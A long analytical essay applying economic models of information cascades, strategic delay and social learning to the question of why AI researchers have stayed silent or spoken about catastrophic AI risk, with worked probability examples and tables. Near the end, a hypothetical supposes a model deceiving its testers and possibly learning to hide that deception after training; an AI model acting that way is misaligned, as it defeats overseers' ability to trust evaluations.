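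Prolonged silence means different things in the two models. In Zhang's, people choose between two visible actions, comparable to publicly warning of danger and publicly denying it. If nobody does either for years, researchers learn that nobody has very good evidence, but not which way the evidence points. In Chamley and Gale's, only worried people have an action to take, so each quiet year is further evidence against the danger. AI is probably closer to Chamley and Gale's model, because most people who think nothing is wrong have no reason to issue a statement about it, although some prominent researchers have publicly dismissed the risk. The more often people who see no danger say so publicly, the less a general silence should reassure anyone.

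### Similar choices without a cascade

When people can choose when to act, their choices can also look copied when they are not. In Gul and Lundholm's model (*Endogenous Timing and the Clustering of Agents' Decisions*, 1995), agents choose both an action and a time to take it, and their decisions cluster even though they use their information efficiently.

Suppose Ann and Bob each have one piece of evidence about AI risk, scored from 0 to 100, and the true danger is the sum of the two scores. Each wants to publish an accurate estimate, and waiting is worse for whoever has the more alarming evidence. Ann has 60 and Bob has 40. If they had to publish at the same moment, each would assume the other had the average score of 50, so Ann would publish 110 and Bob 90. If they can choose when to publish, Ann waits until someone with a score of 60 would publish. Since Bob hasn't published by then,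 she can infer that his score is below 60, so she guesses 30 and publishes 90. Bob works out her 60 from her estimate, adds his 40 and publishes 100.

The two estimates are now 10 apart instead of 20. Bob used all of his own evidence and all of Ann's, though an outsider might think he had copied her. Ann also learned something, because Bob had not spoken yet. The person with the most extreme evidence goes first, roughly as in a field where the most alarmed people speak first.

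This works because an estimate can take any value, so each one reveals exactly what its author knows. Someone deciding only whether to sign a warning reveals much less. Bikhchandani and colleagues add that with more than two people, choices are still similar, but only the last two bunch together in time. Gul and Lundholm's result is therefore a reason not to treat agreement among researchers as proof of a cascade, but it does not explain why many people would speak within a few weeks of one another.

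Waiting does not require a cascade either. Wagner (2018) studied investors with different information and found that even when their information could not produce a cascade, every robust equilibrium involved delay, because each investor expected that someone else might go first. How long an investor waits then becomes a noisy signal to the others. Strategic delay is therefore a separate explanation of silence, which can be true when the cascade explanation is false.

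### When people choose again and again

All of these models still give each person one piece of evidence and one irreversible decision, whereas researchers keep getting new results and can decide every year whether to speak. Caplin and Leahy (1994), in *Business as Usual, Market Crashes, and Wisdom after the Fact*, studied firms in a similar position, which keep receiving private information about an investment and can see what other firms have done. For a while all the firms carry on as usual, and what each has learned stays "trapped in private hands". Then a few firms have enough evidence to change course, and the others learn from this and respond together.

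In a small version for AI, a thousand researchers might each receive one new signal a year, 70 percent accurate, and each speak up only once they are 95 percent sure that the risk is serious. To be that sure, a researcher needs worrying signals to outnumber reassuring ones by four. Nobody can reach that lead in the first three years, so nobody speaks whether the risk is serious or not. In the fourth year, about 240 researchers reach it if the risk is serious and about 8 if it is not, so the number who speak lets the whole field tell almost at once whether the risk is serious.

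In this example, silence during the first three years is no evidence of safety, because it would have happened either way. Silence in the fourth year would be overwhelming evidence of safety, since 240 people should have spoken by then if there were danger. Whether a long silence is reassuring depends on whether researchers have had time to become sure enough to speak, which is hard for an outsider to judge. Bikhchandani and colleagues note that wrong cascades do not occur in Caplin and Leahy's model, because by the end the firms have so many signals that they practically know the truth. But in the example, everyone's evidence is independent and keeps arriving. Researchers who all read the same few papers would reach the threshold together or not at all, and could all be wrong.

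Repeated choice therefore makes permanent mistaken silence less likely than in the 1992 cascade model. The field eventually reaches the right view, but it loses time. Murto and Välimäki (2013), in *Delay and Information Aggregation in Stopping Games with Private Information*, found something similar in large groups whose members each decide when to invest. Beliefs converge to the truth, but "learning takes place too late". People end up better off than if they could not watch one another, but worse off than if they had pooled what they knew. For most investments, learning late only costs money, but a correct warning about catastrophe may be worthless if it comes too late.

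### Is the order only an idealisation?

A defender of the cascade explanation can reply that the fixed order is just an assumption economists make to simplify the mathematics, and that the explanation only requires some people to choose before others.

*Dynamic Equilibrium Bunching* (Wang, 2011) models people who choose when to invest and looks for equilibria in which people with the same evidence behave differently. In these equilibria, a small group acts on its own signals while everybody else watches. If enough of the group invest, everybody else follows, and if too few do, nobody else ever invests. If the result is in between, another group takes its turn. The group has to be the right size, because members of a larger group would rather wait and learn from the others, and outsiders watching a smaller one would gain too little by waiting.

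With the numbers used above, a discount factor of 0.9, and starting odds very slightly against speaking, as Wang's assumptions require, the group has two members. If both speak, everyone speaks. If neither does, the field is silent for good. If they split, another two decide. When the risk is serious, the field ends up speaking 84 percent of the time, the same as in the fixed-order model when undecided people follow their own signals. With a discount factor of 0.7, the group has six members. As people become perfectly patient, the group in the least efficient of Wang's equilibria shrinks to one person at a time, which matches the fixed-order model even though nobody imposed an order.

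Wang's model assumes that each person knows how large the current group is and whether he or she belongs to it. No one has divided AI researchers into such groups. Fame might determine who goes first instead, if everyone knows which few people the rest are watching, and a field with a few celebrated founders could come close to this. But if researchers don't agree on who should go first, Chamley and Gale's equilibrium, where everyone hesitates in the same way, seems the better description. Wang shows that this equilibrium is more wasteful, because the losses from delay cancel all the benefit of watching others.

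In the most efficient equilibrium of Wang's model with patient people, cascades of investment disappear because people keep investing one by one according to their own signals, but cascades of not investing remain. If investing stands for warning about AI risk, a field could always correct a mistaken wave of warnings but could still get stuck in a mistaken silence.

*Social Learning Equilibria* (2012) provides more general support. It replaces the details of who moves when with a static condition that everyone's final choice must be the best one given what they end up knowing. This condition covers every equilibrium of every game of this kind, as long as all the players want the same thing, and it still yields results about agreement and herding. The view a field finally settles on therefore depends much less on the order in which people choose than the objection suggests.

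So the defender is right that a well-informed field can still end up wrongly silent when researchers choose when to speak. But people usually ask about AI researchers' silence while it is still going on or soon after it has ended, and at that stage its meaning depends heavily on the order of moves. In the fixed-order cascade, a silent researcher has already made her decision, whereas under free timing she may still be waiting to make it. Her waiting turns into something like a cascade only if it ends in collapse, with worried people lowering their estimates because nobody spoke.

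### How long the wait lasts and how it ends

Waiting becomes a less plausible explanation the longer the silence lasts, and few people would accept it for a silence of thirty years. In *Social Learning with Endogenous Timing*, Hauser, Murto and Välimäki (2023) let people in the standard cascade model choose when to act, and found two very different equilibria. In the one they call the rush equilibrium, everybody copies the first person to act, so decisions are fast and often wrong. In the other, people act on their own evidence at a slow, random rate, and the field eventually learns the truth.

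For a large field with two equally strong kinds of signal, their result gives the average time until the truth comes out in the slow equilibrium as (1 − γ)² / (γr), where γ is how sure the most confident people are at the start and r is the rate at which the value of acting declines. With γ at 70 percent and r at 10 percent a year, the average is about 1.3 years. For an average of ten years, r would have to be about 1.3 percent a year, which would mean that researchers hardly cared whether a warning came now or a decade later. That is believable of someone who thinks dangerous AI is a problem for the next century, but hard to believe of someone who fears it soon. Strategic waiting can thus easily explain a few years of silence among worried researchers, but it needs additional assumptions to explain decades of silence.

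In nearly all of these models, the delay ends abruptly. In Chamley and Gale's, a period of very little investment is followed by a surge or a collapse. In Zhang's, everyone follows the first mover at once, and in the slow equilibrium of Hauser and colleagues, each decision can set off a wave of others. In the fixed-order model, by contrast, people can speak only one turn at a time even after a cascade of silence breaks. Under free timing, many worried people are already waiting for a reason to act, and one credible statement can lead them all to do so within days.

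If researchers were waiting to learn from their colleagues, we would therefore expect a sudden burst of statements like the one in 2023. But the burst is weak evidence of waiting, because a single striking public event could persuade many people at once without any of them having watched the others, and fear of disapproval can also disappear suddenly. Changes in private opinion are a better test. If researchers had been waiting, their confidential estimates of the danger should have risen soon after the statements that ended the silence.

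## When silence cannot be seen as a choice

The cascade model works only if people can see when others decide to stay silent, as well as when they decide to speak. But a researcher who declines to sign a warning about AI looks the same to her colleagues as one who never opened the email asking for signatures.

If Carol doesn't know whether Ann and Bob ever considered the question, she can learn much less from their silence, and perhaps not enough to outweigh her own evidence.

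Many decisions are visible only when someone acts. A doctor may know how many others have prescribed a new drug, but not how many considered it and stayed with the old one. Petitions, the example closest to the AI case, show how many people have signed but not how many have refused.

### Why nobody should copy an invisible choice

*Aggregate information cascades* (Guarino, Harmgart and Huck, 2011) contains the first model of this situation. People choose in a random order without knowing their place in it, and each learns only how many earlier people took the visible action. A researcher in this position might know that three colleagues have publicly warned of catastrophe, but not whether three others or three hundred have thought about doing so.

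People with reassuring evidence can end up speaking because so many others have, in a cascade of speech, but a cascade of silence cannot occur in equilibrium, where each person's behaviour is the best response to everyone else's.

The proof is by contradiction and assumes that everyone who sees no speakers stays silent, whatever their own evidence. The first person sees no speakers and says nothing, so the next person also sees none and says nothing, and so on. Nobody ever speaks, whether the risk is serious or not, so the absence of speakers carries no information. A researcher with a worrying signal then has only that signal to go on. If signals are 70 percent accurate, she puts the chance of serious risk at 70 percent and would do better to speak, which contradicts the assumption that silence was her best response. Guarino and colleagues also show that a higher count of speakers is never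 weaker evidence of serious risk than a lower one, which rules out a cascade of silence after any number of speakers.

*Social learning with partial and aggregate information* (Cavatorta, Guarino and Huck, 2024) proves the stronger result that a person who sees no speakers should follow her own signal whatever strategy the others use, even if they make mistakes. Seeing no speakers is most reassuring when every worried colleague would have spoken. If some would keep quiet out of timidity or confusion, it is weaker evidence, and she has more reason to rely on her own signal.

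In a large group, however, the margin is very thin. If signals are right 70 percent of the time, a researcher with a worrying result who sees that nobody has spoken should put the chance of serious risk at 60 percent in a group of three, 51 percent in a group of ten and barely over 50 percent in a group of 19. If the risk is serious, each person who gets a turn before anyone has spoken speaks with probability 0.7, so in a large group about 1.4 people get such a turn on average. If the risk is not serious, each speaks with probability 0.3, and the average is about 3.3. A researcher is therefore about 7/3 times as likely to be in that position if the risk is not serious, which almost cancels the evidence from her worrying result.

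With a margin that small, even a slight reluctance to speak could matter. Suppose researchers speak only if they are at least 55 percent sure that the risk is serious. In a field of 20,000, worried researchers who see no speakers can't all speak, because the absence of speakers would then lower their estimates to 50 percent. They can't all stay silent either, because silence would then carry no information and their estimates would be 70 percent. In equilibrium, each speaks with a probability of about 1 in 3,700, much as in Chamley and Gale's model of waiting. If the risk is serious, the chance that the whole field stays silent to the end is only about 2 percent. So a slight reluctance to speak delays the first warning but does not restore the cascade of silence.

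Speech can still cascade. Even a researcher with a reassuring signal should join in once she sees two speakers in a group of three, four in a group of ten, or seven in a group of 19. Each further speaker strengthens the case for joining in, because someone who doesn't know her place in the order can't tell which speakers were only following. Bikhchandani and colleagues note in their survey that a cascade of speech is certain to happen eventually in a large population, whether or not the speakers are right.

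That is a poor description of AI researchers, most of whom have never issued such a warning. At least one of the model's assumptions must fail for them, and the most doubtful is that people know nothing about their place in the order. A researcher in 2022 knew that the question had been open for many years and that thousands of people had had time to think about it.

### What a long silence reveals

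An empty taxi queue may mean that taxis come so often that nobody has to wait, or that it isn't a taxi queue. The example comes from *Biased social learning* (Herrera and Hörner, 2013), in whose model refusals are also invisible but people know the time. People arrive at random moments, at an average rate that everybody knows, and each must choose on arrival whether to invest. An investment leaves a dated record, but someone who declines leaves no sign of having arrived.

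Each month without an investment makes it more likely that some people have arrived and declined. Everyone's estimate that investing is worthwhile therefore falls steadily while nobody invests and jumps when somebody does. The lower this estimate, the stronger the evidence a person needs before investing. After long enough without an investment, even the strongest evidence anyone can receive may be too weak, and then nobody invests again.

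Once people know the date, a cascade of silence is possible, and the proof by Guarino and colleagues no longer works. That proof relied on the absence of speakers being uninformative if people who see no speakers always stay silent. But when people know the date, they can speak on worrying evidence in the early years and ignore it later. Early silence is then informative, because a worried researcher would have spoken. Later silence adds no information, but people still know what they learned from the early silence.

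The two-signal example shows how quickly this can happen. Suppose researchers consider AI risk at random times, worried ones speak at once, and signals are 70 percent accurate. If nobody has spoken by the time 2.1 researchers on average would have considered the question, the odds of serious risk have fallen from even to 3 to 7. That cancels a worrying signal, so worried researchers stay silent from then on. The chance that the field reaches this point without a warning is 53 percent if the risk is not serious and 23 percent if it is. In the original model, where everyone's choices are visible, the chance that nobody ever speaks about a serious risk was 19.5 percent.

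Hiding the refusals therefore makes little difference, provided that everybody knows how many people have probably looked. What people should believe after a silence depends only on the arrival rate (how often researchers examine the question) multiplied by the length of the silence. So a silence of a given length is less reassuring when fewer people were looking. If one researcher a year examines the question, it takes about two years of silence to cancel a worrying signal, and if one does so every ten years, it takes about 21 years.

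Herrera and Hörner show that when evidence comes in many strengths, a property of the evidence determines whether hiding refusals to speak makes permanent silence more or less likely. As the silence continues, researchers need stronger evidence before they speak, so speakers become rarer whether or not the risk is serious. The effect of hiding refusals depends on whether speakers become rarer faster when the risk is serious or when it isn't.

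- If the proportional drop is larger when the risk is serious, further silence becomes less revealing, researchers raise their standards more slowly, and permanent silence is less likely than it would be with visible refusals.
- If the drop is larger when the risk is not serious, silence becomes more revealing as it goes on, and permanent silence is more likely than with visible refusals.

This property is called an increasing or decreasing hazard ratio. The hazard rate is the rate at which people who would still speak drop out as the standard of evidence rises, and the ratio compares this rate when the risk is serious with the rate when it is not. Nobody knows which case applies to evidence about AI risk. More speech can also leave people worse off. In a version of the model that ends with the first investment, when the hazard ratio increases and refusals are invisible, somebody is more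 likely to invest, but people are worse off on average because the extra investments include too many bad ones.

In that version nobody gains by waiting, so a long silence can be informative even without strategic delay. But Herrera and Hörner point out that the result depends on everybody knowing the arrival rate and on only one action being hidden. AI researchers don't know the rate, because nobody publishes how many people examined the case for catastrophe last year and came away reassured.

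### How people read an absence in the laboratory

Cavatorta, Guarino and Huck tested the version in which people don't know their place in the order. They recruited 195 subjects, mostly undergraduates at University College London, and put them in groups of 3, 10 or 19. In each round, a computer made a "project" good or bad with equal probability, and each subject received a ball whose colour correctly indicated which it was 70 percent of the time. Subjects then predicted whether the project was good or bad. Besides the colour of their ball, they knew only how many earlier people had predicted that it was good. They earned £7 for each correct prediction in three rounds drawn at random.

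To stop subjects from working out their place in the order from how long they had waited, the experimenters had each one fill in a complete plan before the round began. The plan gave a prediction for every possible count and both colours of ball, which meant 38 decisions a round in the largest groups. The computer then assigned places and signals and carried out the plans. The experimenters can also see directly when a subject would ignore a signal, because each plan includes the predictions for both colours.

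In the table, "investing" means predicting that the project is good, which corresponds to speaking.

| | Groups of 3 | Groups of 10 | Groups of 19 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier investments needed to outweigh a bad signal | 2 | 4 | 7 |
| Invested with a good signal after seeing no investments (theory: 100%) | 71% | 46% | 41% |
| Invested overall: theory | 54% | 59% | 59% |
| Invested overall: observed | 47% | 40% | 37% |
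| Invested when the project was good: theory | 75% | 83% | 84% |
| Invested when the project was good: observed | 63% | 51% | 49% |
| Correct predictions: theory | 72% | 74% | 75% |
| Correct predictions: observed | 66% | 61% | 63% |

When subjects saw that nobody else had invested, 51 percent of their plans in groups of ten and 54 percent in groups of 19 were not to invest whichever ball they received as a private signal. Theory rules out this kind of cascade, in which people settle on the action that others cannot see. A subject who ignored everyone else and followed the ball would have been right 70 percent of the time. On average, subjects in every group size did worse than that, even though they also had information about others.

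Holding back was not very irrational by the standard of the theory, in which someone in a large group who has a good signal and sees no investments should put the chance that the project is good at close to 50 percent. But many subjects with good signals were holding back, so seeing no investments was weaker evidence against the project than it would be among the perfect reasoners the theory assumes. Given how people actually behaved, the chance that the project was good in this situation was about 62 percent in groups of ten and 58 percent in groups of 19. Subjects failed to allow for the possibility that others were as hesitant as they were.

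Cavatorta and colleagues also estimated that subjects in groups of 19 gave their own good signals too little weight, treating a signal that should have multiplied the odds by 2.3 as if it multiplied them by about 1.3. In most earlier cascade experiments, people gave their own signal too much weight, but the designs made it hard to detect the opposite error. Subjects in this experiment also gave their own bad signals too much weight. In groups of 19, those with a bad signal invested only 55 percent of the time once enough others had invested to outweigh it, when they should always have invested. Subjects read too much into others not investing and too little into others investing, and both errors reduced investment.

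None of this came from fear. The instructions described the choice as a prediction so that neither option would sound riskier, both kinds of correct answer earned the same reward, and nobody could lose standing with colleagues. The finding is the best evidence that a cascade of silence could arise among people who see only the speakers, but it comes from students predicting the state of an imaginary project, in groups far smaller than a research field.

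The results also bear on petitions and open letters, which show how many people signed but not how many refused. In groups of 19, subjects with a good signal invested 41 percent of the time when they saw zero or one investments, 49 percent when they saw two, and 83 percent when they saw seven. If worried researchers behave similarly, a letter that displays two signatures may put off some of the people who agree with it, and its organisers might do better to hide the count until it is high. Every group in the experiment saw a count, so the results can't show how many more people would sign if it were hidden.

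Guarino, Huck and Harmgart (2008) proposed on theoretical grounds, in *When half the truth is better than the truth*, that central agencies, for example in health, might do best to withhold information from the public. By their reasoning, only a visible choice can set off a cascade, so an agency worried about overuse of a new treatment should not reveal how many doctors have adopted it. Cavatorta and colleagues warn against relying on this, because in their larger groups people chose the visible action less often than the invisible one.

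### Twenty silent colleagues

Every subject in the experiment knew that everybody else had received a ball, but Carol doesn't know whether her colleagues have any evidence about AI risk. This makes anything she infers from their silence much weaker still.

Suppose she has twenty colleagues who have never spoken about the risk, and that one in ten researchers has examined the question. Those who have examined it receive a signal that is 70 percent accurate and speak if it is worrying. The others say nothing either way. If the risk is serious, a colleague is silent with probability 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.3, or 0.93. If it is not, the probability is 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.7, or 0.97. The silence of all twenty therefore multiplies the odds of serious risk by

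(0.93 / 0.97)²⁰ ≈ 0.43

The silence of one colleague who had certainly examined the question would multiply the odds by 0.3/0.7, or about 0.43, so it is about as much evidence as the silence of twenty colleagues who may not have examined it.

The twenty silences are weaker evidence than two silences from people known to have looked, because silence is a reason to think that fewer of the twenty looked. Carol would otherwise expect two of them to have looked. If she starts from even odds on the risk, their silence should lower that estimate to about 1.2.

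The answer depends heavily on the share who have looked. In the table, Carol starts at even odds, has a worrying result of her own and then takes account of the twenty silences.

| Share of researchers who have examined the question | Factor by which twenty silences multiply the odds | Carol's estimate of serious risk |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.92 | 68% |
| 10% | 0.43 | 50% |
| 25% | 0.10 | 19% |
| 50% | 0.005 | 1% |
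| 100% | 0.00000004 | 1 in 10 million |

One in ten is a plausible figure for AI researchers, since about that share of respondents to AI Impacts' 2023 survey reported a particular interest in the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines. The share who had weighed the case for catastrophe could be lower, since some interested researchers may not have done so, or higher, since others may have weighed it quickly without much interest.

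If Carol believes that one in ten of her colleagues have looked, she is exactly undecided. If she believes that a quarter have, she will confidently set aside her own result, and if she believes that almost none have, she will keep it. Her decision depends on a fact about her colleagues that she can't observe and may never have thought about.

She could resolve some of this uncertainty by reasoning. Suppose she thinks there is a 90 percent chance that all twenty colleagues have examined the question and a 10 percent chance that none of them has. If all twenty had looked and there were no danger, about six would still have received a misleading worrying signal and spoken up. Since nobody has spoken up, probably nobody looked, and the twenty silences multiply the odds of danger by only 0.99, which is almost no evidence. Three silent colleagues would multiply the odds by 0.30, because three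 people who had all looked could easily stay silent if there were no danger. Silence from a larger group can therefore be less reassuring than silence from a smaller one.

This calculation assumes that her colleagues act on their own evidence. If they have been deferring to one another, unanimous silence is less surprising even if all of them looked. But then most of them are repeating the judgement of a few people, so it would still be a mistake to count each silence as separate evidence.

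Silence can also persist among people who have no evidence to set aside. *Informative Imitation* (2026) models people who see the choices of their most recent predecessors but can't tell whether those predecessors were informed. Uninformed people who need strong evidence to act will take a risky action only if every predecessor they can see has taken it. If speaking about AI risk is the risky action, one quiet colleague is enough to keep such a person quiet, and the next person then sees a silence that reflects no judgement about AI.

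### Mistaking how many people have looked

The arithmetic suggests that a cascade of silence about AI risk would come mainly from researchers overestimating how many others have examined the question. In Herrera and Hörner's setting, people know the true rate at which others examine it, and in the two-signal example a field facing a serious risk falls silent for good in 23 percent of cases. If everyone instead believes the rate is ten times what it is, worried researchers stop speaking up once they expect 2.1 people to have looked, when the true average is 0.21. If the risk is serious, there is an 86 percent chance that nobody has spoken by then. Researchers then put the chance of serious risk at 30 percent before considering their own evidence, although the silence justifies lowering it only from 50 to 48 percent.

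An underestimate has the opposite effect. If everyone believes the rate is a tenth of its true value, worried researchers keep speaking until, on average, about 21 people have looked. By then, someone would almost certainly have warned about a serious risk. The same is true of a risk that isn't serious, because some of the 21 would have misleading evidence.

The cascade explanation is more plausible where refusals are visible, as they sometimes are. If somebody circulates a letter among ten people in a laboratory, all ten know who was asked and who didn't sign. Researchers also hear colleagues dismiss the risk over lunch. Within such a circle, the original model applies fairly well, and Carol may have good reason to count Ann and Bob as people who have considered the risk. But outsiders see only the missing signatures, so a local cascade can spread through the field only if they mistake the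 silence of people who were never asked for the refusals of people who considered signing.

A field-wide cascade of silence is therefore possible mainly if researchers overestimate how many of their colleagues have examined the question. This is an easy mistake to make, because those who have examined it and those who have not are equally quiet. The students in London made a related mistake even though they knew that everybody had a signal. A simple survey could detect the error by asking researchers what share of their colleagues have seriously studied the case for catastrophe, then comparing their answers with the share who say they have done so themselves. If the guesses are far too high, researchers are making the mistake that the cascade explanation requires. If researchers already know that hardly anyone has studied the case, they have little reason to be reassured by the silence, and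 something else must be keeping the worried ones quiet.

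## When private evidence is graded, shared or never gathered

A researcher who has studied the case for catastrophe rarely has the kind of evidence the cascade model assumes. In the model, each person privately receives one of two equally strong signals. An AI researcher's evidence about the danger comes mostly from published arguments, reports of how AI systems behave and forecasts of progress, all of which her colleagues can also read. Some of this evidence is much stronger than the rest, and she may never have read most of it.

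A defender of the model can answer that a private signal may be someone's own impression of a public argument. Two people who read the same argument can judge its strength differently, and nobody else can see either judgment, so researchers still have something private to set aside. But these impressions fit the model less well, because they come in degrees, people can explain them to one another, and readers of the same argument are likely to make the same mistakes.

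### Evidence that comes in degrees

Carol set aside her worrying result because her colleagues' silence outweighed it. With strong enough evidence, she would have spoken whatever they did. A mistaken silence can last forever only if no one can receive evidence that strong.

Economists call private signals bounded if there is a limit to how far any one of them can move a person's estimate, and unbounded if there is no limit. With unbounded signals, there is always a chance that someone will receive evidence strong enough to overturn any confidence short of certainty. Smith and Sørensen (2000) showed in *Pathological Outcomes of Observational Learning* that people who choose in a fixed order eventually all make the right choice if signals are unbounded, but can settle on the wrong one if signals are bounded.

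To see why, suppose that signals are unbounded and that an onlooker's estimate of serious risk has settled at 10 percent after a long silence. Each further researcher still has some chance of receiving evidence strong enough to make her speak, and that chance is higher if the risk is serious. Whether each researcher speaks therefore gives the onlooker a little more evidence, and with enough researchers she would learn the truth. So her estimate can't have settled at 10 percent. It can settle only at 0 or 100 percent, and a rational person who keeps learning does not become certain of something false.

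Bikhchandani and colleagues' 2021 survey gives an example of each kind of signal. In both, a researcher's evidence is a score between 0 and 1, and high scores are more likely if the risk is serious. In the bounded example, the score alone can leave her anywhere from 25 to 75 percent sure that the risk is serious. In the unbounded example, the range is 0 to 100 percent. The table shows what follows in the fixed-order model if the starting odds are even and the first eight researchers stay silent.

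| | Bounded | Unbounded |
|---|---|---|
| Onlooker's estimate of serious risk after eight silences | 25% | 6% |
| Chance that the ninth researcher speaks if the risk is serious | 1% | 11% |
| Onlooker's estimate if the ninth researcher does speak | 50% | 67% |
| Chance at the start that nobody ever speaks about a serious risk | 15% | 0% |
| Chance at the start that nobody ever speaks about a risk that is not serious | 44% | 64% |

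In the bounded example, nobody ever ignores her own evidence completely, because the onlooker's estimate falls towards 25 percent without reaching it. But speaking becomes so rare that the silence can last forever. Economists call this a limit cascade. *A Practical Approach to Social Learning* (2020) describes the same contrast after eight identical choices. The chance that the next person chooses differently remains significant if signals are unbounded, while public belief quickly stabilises if they are bounded.

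Even with unbounded signals, a mistaken silence can last a long time. Bikhchandani and colleagues report that the average time before everyone settles on the right choice can be finite or infinite, depending on how likely extremely strong signals are. In the unbounded example, the chance that the first hundred researchers all stay silent about a serious risk is only 0.3 percent, but such silences can last so long that the average wait for the first warning is infinite.

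Data may not be able to show which example is closer to AI. Bikhchandani and colleagues say that no data could settle whether signals are bounded, because extremely rare decisive signals look the same in practice as no decisive signals. They regard the choice between the two assumptions as largely a matter of convenience. In a field of 20,000 people, decisive evidence that reaches one researcher in a million would probably reach no one.

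Their reply defends the cascade explanation against the claim that a mistaken silence is impossible in principle, but it doesn't show that a long one is likely. That depends on how common strong evidence is. Evidence that settles whether a system would cause a catastrophe is hard to get before anyone has built one capable of it, so the bounded example probably better describes most of the field's history. It is a worse description of a researcher inside a company who has watched a new system do something alarming.

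### Stating a probability or signing a letter

The model also allows people only two actions, but a researcher who can state a probability reveals much more. Suppose signals are 70 percent accurate and everybody publicly states how likely they think a serious risk is. Ann's signal is reassuring, so she says 30 percent. Bob's is worrying, so he says 50 percent, and Carol can work out both signals from the two numbers. Because no evidence is lost, a cascade never starts.

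Bikhchandani and colleagues call a choice responsive if even a small change in a person's evidence changes what she does. Signing a joint letter is a very unresponsive choice. The best-known statement, from May 2023, said that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", and someone could agree with that whether she put the chance of extinction at 2 percent or 99 percent. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* reports that the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy puts the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI at 99 percent, while Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning, puts it at effectively zero. Either number is far more informative than a signature or its absence.

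Adding options does not always help, though. Bikhchandani and colleagues consider people who choose among evenly spaced positions from 0 (no serious risk) to 1 (serious risk), where each person's loss is the square of the distance between their position and the truth. With only the two extremes available, Ann picks the one her signal favours, and her expected loss is 0.30. If she can also choose a middle position, "it's impossible to say", her expected loss there is 0.25, so she chooses it whatever her signal is. Bob learns nothing from her choice and does the same, and so does everyone after him.

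The typical error in the position the field settles on is about 0.39 with two options, 0.5 with three and less than 0.2 with five. Five options include 25 and 75 percent, which are close enough to Ann's real estimate that she picks one of them, revealing her signal. But if signals are only 51 percent accurate, even 49 options do no better than three, because Ann's estimate of 49 or 51 percent is still closest to 50. Researchers who speak in round numbers may therefore hide a lot of weak evidence that would be persuasive if combined.

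Graded speech also requires an audience that notices the differences. If colleagues treat everyone who gives an estimate below 5 percent as "not worried", a researcher has no reason to work out whether her estimate is 1 percent or 4 percent.

### When publishing reasons breaks a cascade

Researchers publish their reasons as part of their job, unlike diners, who rarely explain why they chose a restaurant. If researchers published all their evidence about AI risk, and it came from independent sources, the field would eventually reach the right view. A long enough conversation can have the same result. *Asymptotic Learning on Bayesian Social Networks* (2012) models people who act repeatedly and learn from one another in both directions, and they learn the truth even if their signals are bounded.

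Most conversation is more limited than this. Bikhchandani and colleagues point out that people often pass on only some of their reasons and leave out those they got from others. Asking also takes effort, which is harder to justify as the field grows more confident. If Carol thinks her colleagues' choice is 95 percent likely to be right, hearing their reasons can raise her chance of being right by at most five percentage points. If that gain isn't worth the effort of asking, she copies them instead. Bikhchandani and colleagues conclude that wrong cascades can occur even if asking for someone's full reasoning takes very little effort.

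A cascade of silence need not suppress the evidence itself, because researchers can often publish a result without adding a warning about AI risk. For example, a technical paper can report that a model misled its testers without mentioning catastrophe. Once colleagues read the paper, the result becomes public information, which can break a cascade. A cascade is therefore most likely to hide evidence that doesn't fit into ordinary papers, such as a company's unpublished results, a hunch about the speed of progress or a judgement that a familiar argument is better than most people think.

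Researchers also cannot check how their choice to speak or stay silent turned out, as diners can after a bad meal. Bikhchandani and colleagues note that seeing other people's results sometimes ends a wrong cascade. If the risk is serious, researchers may not see the result of staying silent until it is too late.

### Reading the same papers

Since most researchers read the same literature, a misleading literature can mislead them all at once. Suppose the literature points the right way with probability 0.8, and each reader understands it correctly with probability 0.9. If one reader finds it reassuring, that is evidence against serious risk at odds of about 2.8 to 1. Two such readers raise the odds to 3.8 to 1, and ten thousand raise them only to 4 to 1. If each reader had equally accurate but independent evidence, ten reassured readers would give odds of about 35,000 to 1.

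In this example the whole field is wrong one time in five, although nobody has copied anybody. An outsider could easily mistake this for a cascade. But a field in a cascade could correct itself by pooling its members' evidence, while a field with a misleading literature has no other evidence to pool. The misled field's view is also harder to change. One new worrying result, 70 percent accurate, would still leave odds of 1.7 to 1 in favour of silence, down from 4 to 1.

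Deference can also be more reasonable when evidence is shared, even though the resulting agreement is weaker evidence for outsiders. If Carol finds the literature worrying but knows that Ann and Bob have read it and were reassured, she has most likely misread it. Her estimate of serious risk falls to 26 percent, compared with 43 percent in the original model.

People also have to guess how much of what they hear is new. Bohren (2014), in *Informational Herding with Model Misspecification*, studied a setting in which some people see earlier choices and others act alone. If people greatly overestimate how much new information each choice contains, their beliefs become entrenched, even against public evidence, and may be wrong. According to Bikhchandani and colleagues' account of Bohren's work, people who greatly underestimate it never settle on a view, because they dismiss most agreement as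 copying. People who are roughly right about how much copying goes on eventually learn the truth.

Stating probabilities makes overcounting worse. Bikhchandani and colleagues describe a model by Erik Eyster and Matthew Rabin in which everyone assumes that each earlier person relied only on his or her own evidence. Bob adds Ann's evidence to his own. Carol then adds Ann's estimate and Bob's, which already includes Ann's, so she counts Ann's evidence twice. Dan counts it four times. The tenth person counts it 256 times, giving it as much weight as the evidence of the other nine people combined. Everyone becomes very confident, probably in the wrong conclusion if Ann was wrong. The same could happen to people who quote one another's estimates of the probability of doom.

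A field can learn more if its members slightly underestimate how well informed their colleagues are. Arieli, Babichenko and colleagues (2025) found that this mild condescension improves the group's results in a version of the cascade model with unbounded signals. People who condescend rely more on their own evidence, which then shows in their choices. Too much condescension makes the results worse, and so does overrating one's colleagues.

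### One fact, two readings

The same fact can also move two people's estimates of a risk in opposite directions, but only if their starting beliefs lead them to disagree about what the fact means. Different starting estimates of the risk aren't enough. If Ann starts at 5 percent and Bob at 50, but they agree on how likely each result would be under each possibility, every result moves them in the same direction.

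Suppose a laboratory reports that a model often deceived its testers, and that the deception vanished after a short round of corrective training. Ann thinks training removes bad habits, so she considers this result four times as likely if the risk is not serious. Bob thinks a dangerous system would learn to hide its deception, so he considers the result twice as likely if the risk is serious. If both start with a 50 percent estimate that the risk is serious, Ann's falls to 20 percent and Bob's rises to 67 percent.

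Bohren and Hauser (2018), in *Social Learning with Model Misspecification*, studied groups whose members have different models of the world, including wrong ideas about what signals mean and how others reason. According to Bikhchandani and colleagues, these errors can lead people to settle on the wrong choice, disagree permanently or switch back and forth endlessly.

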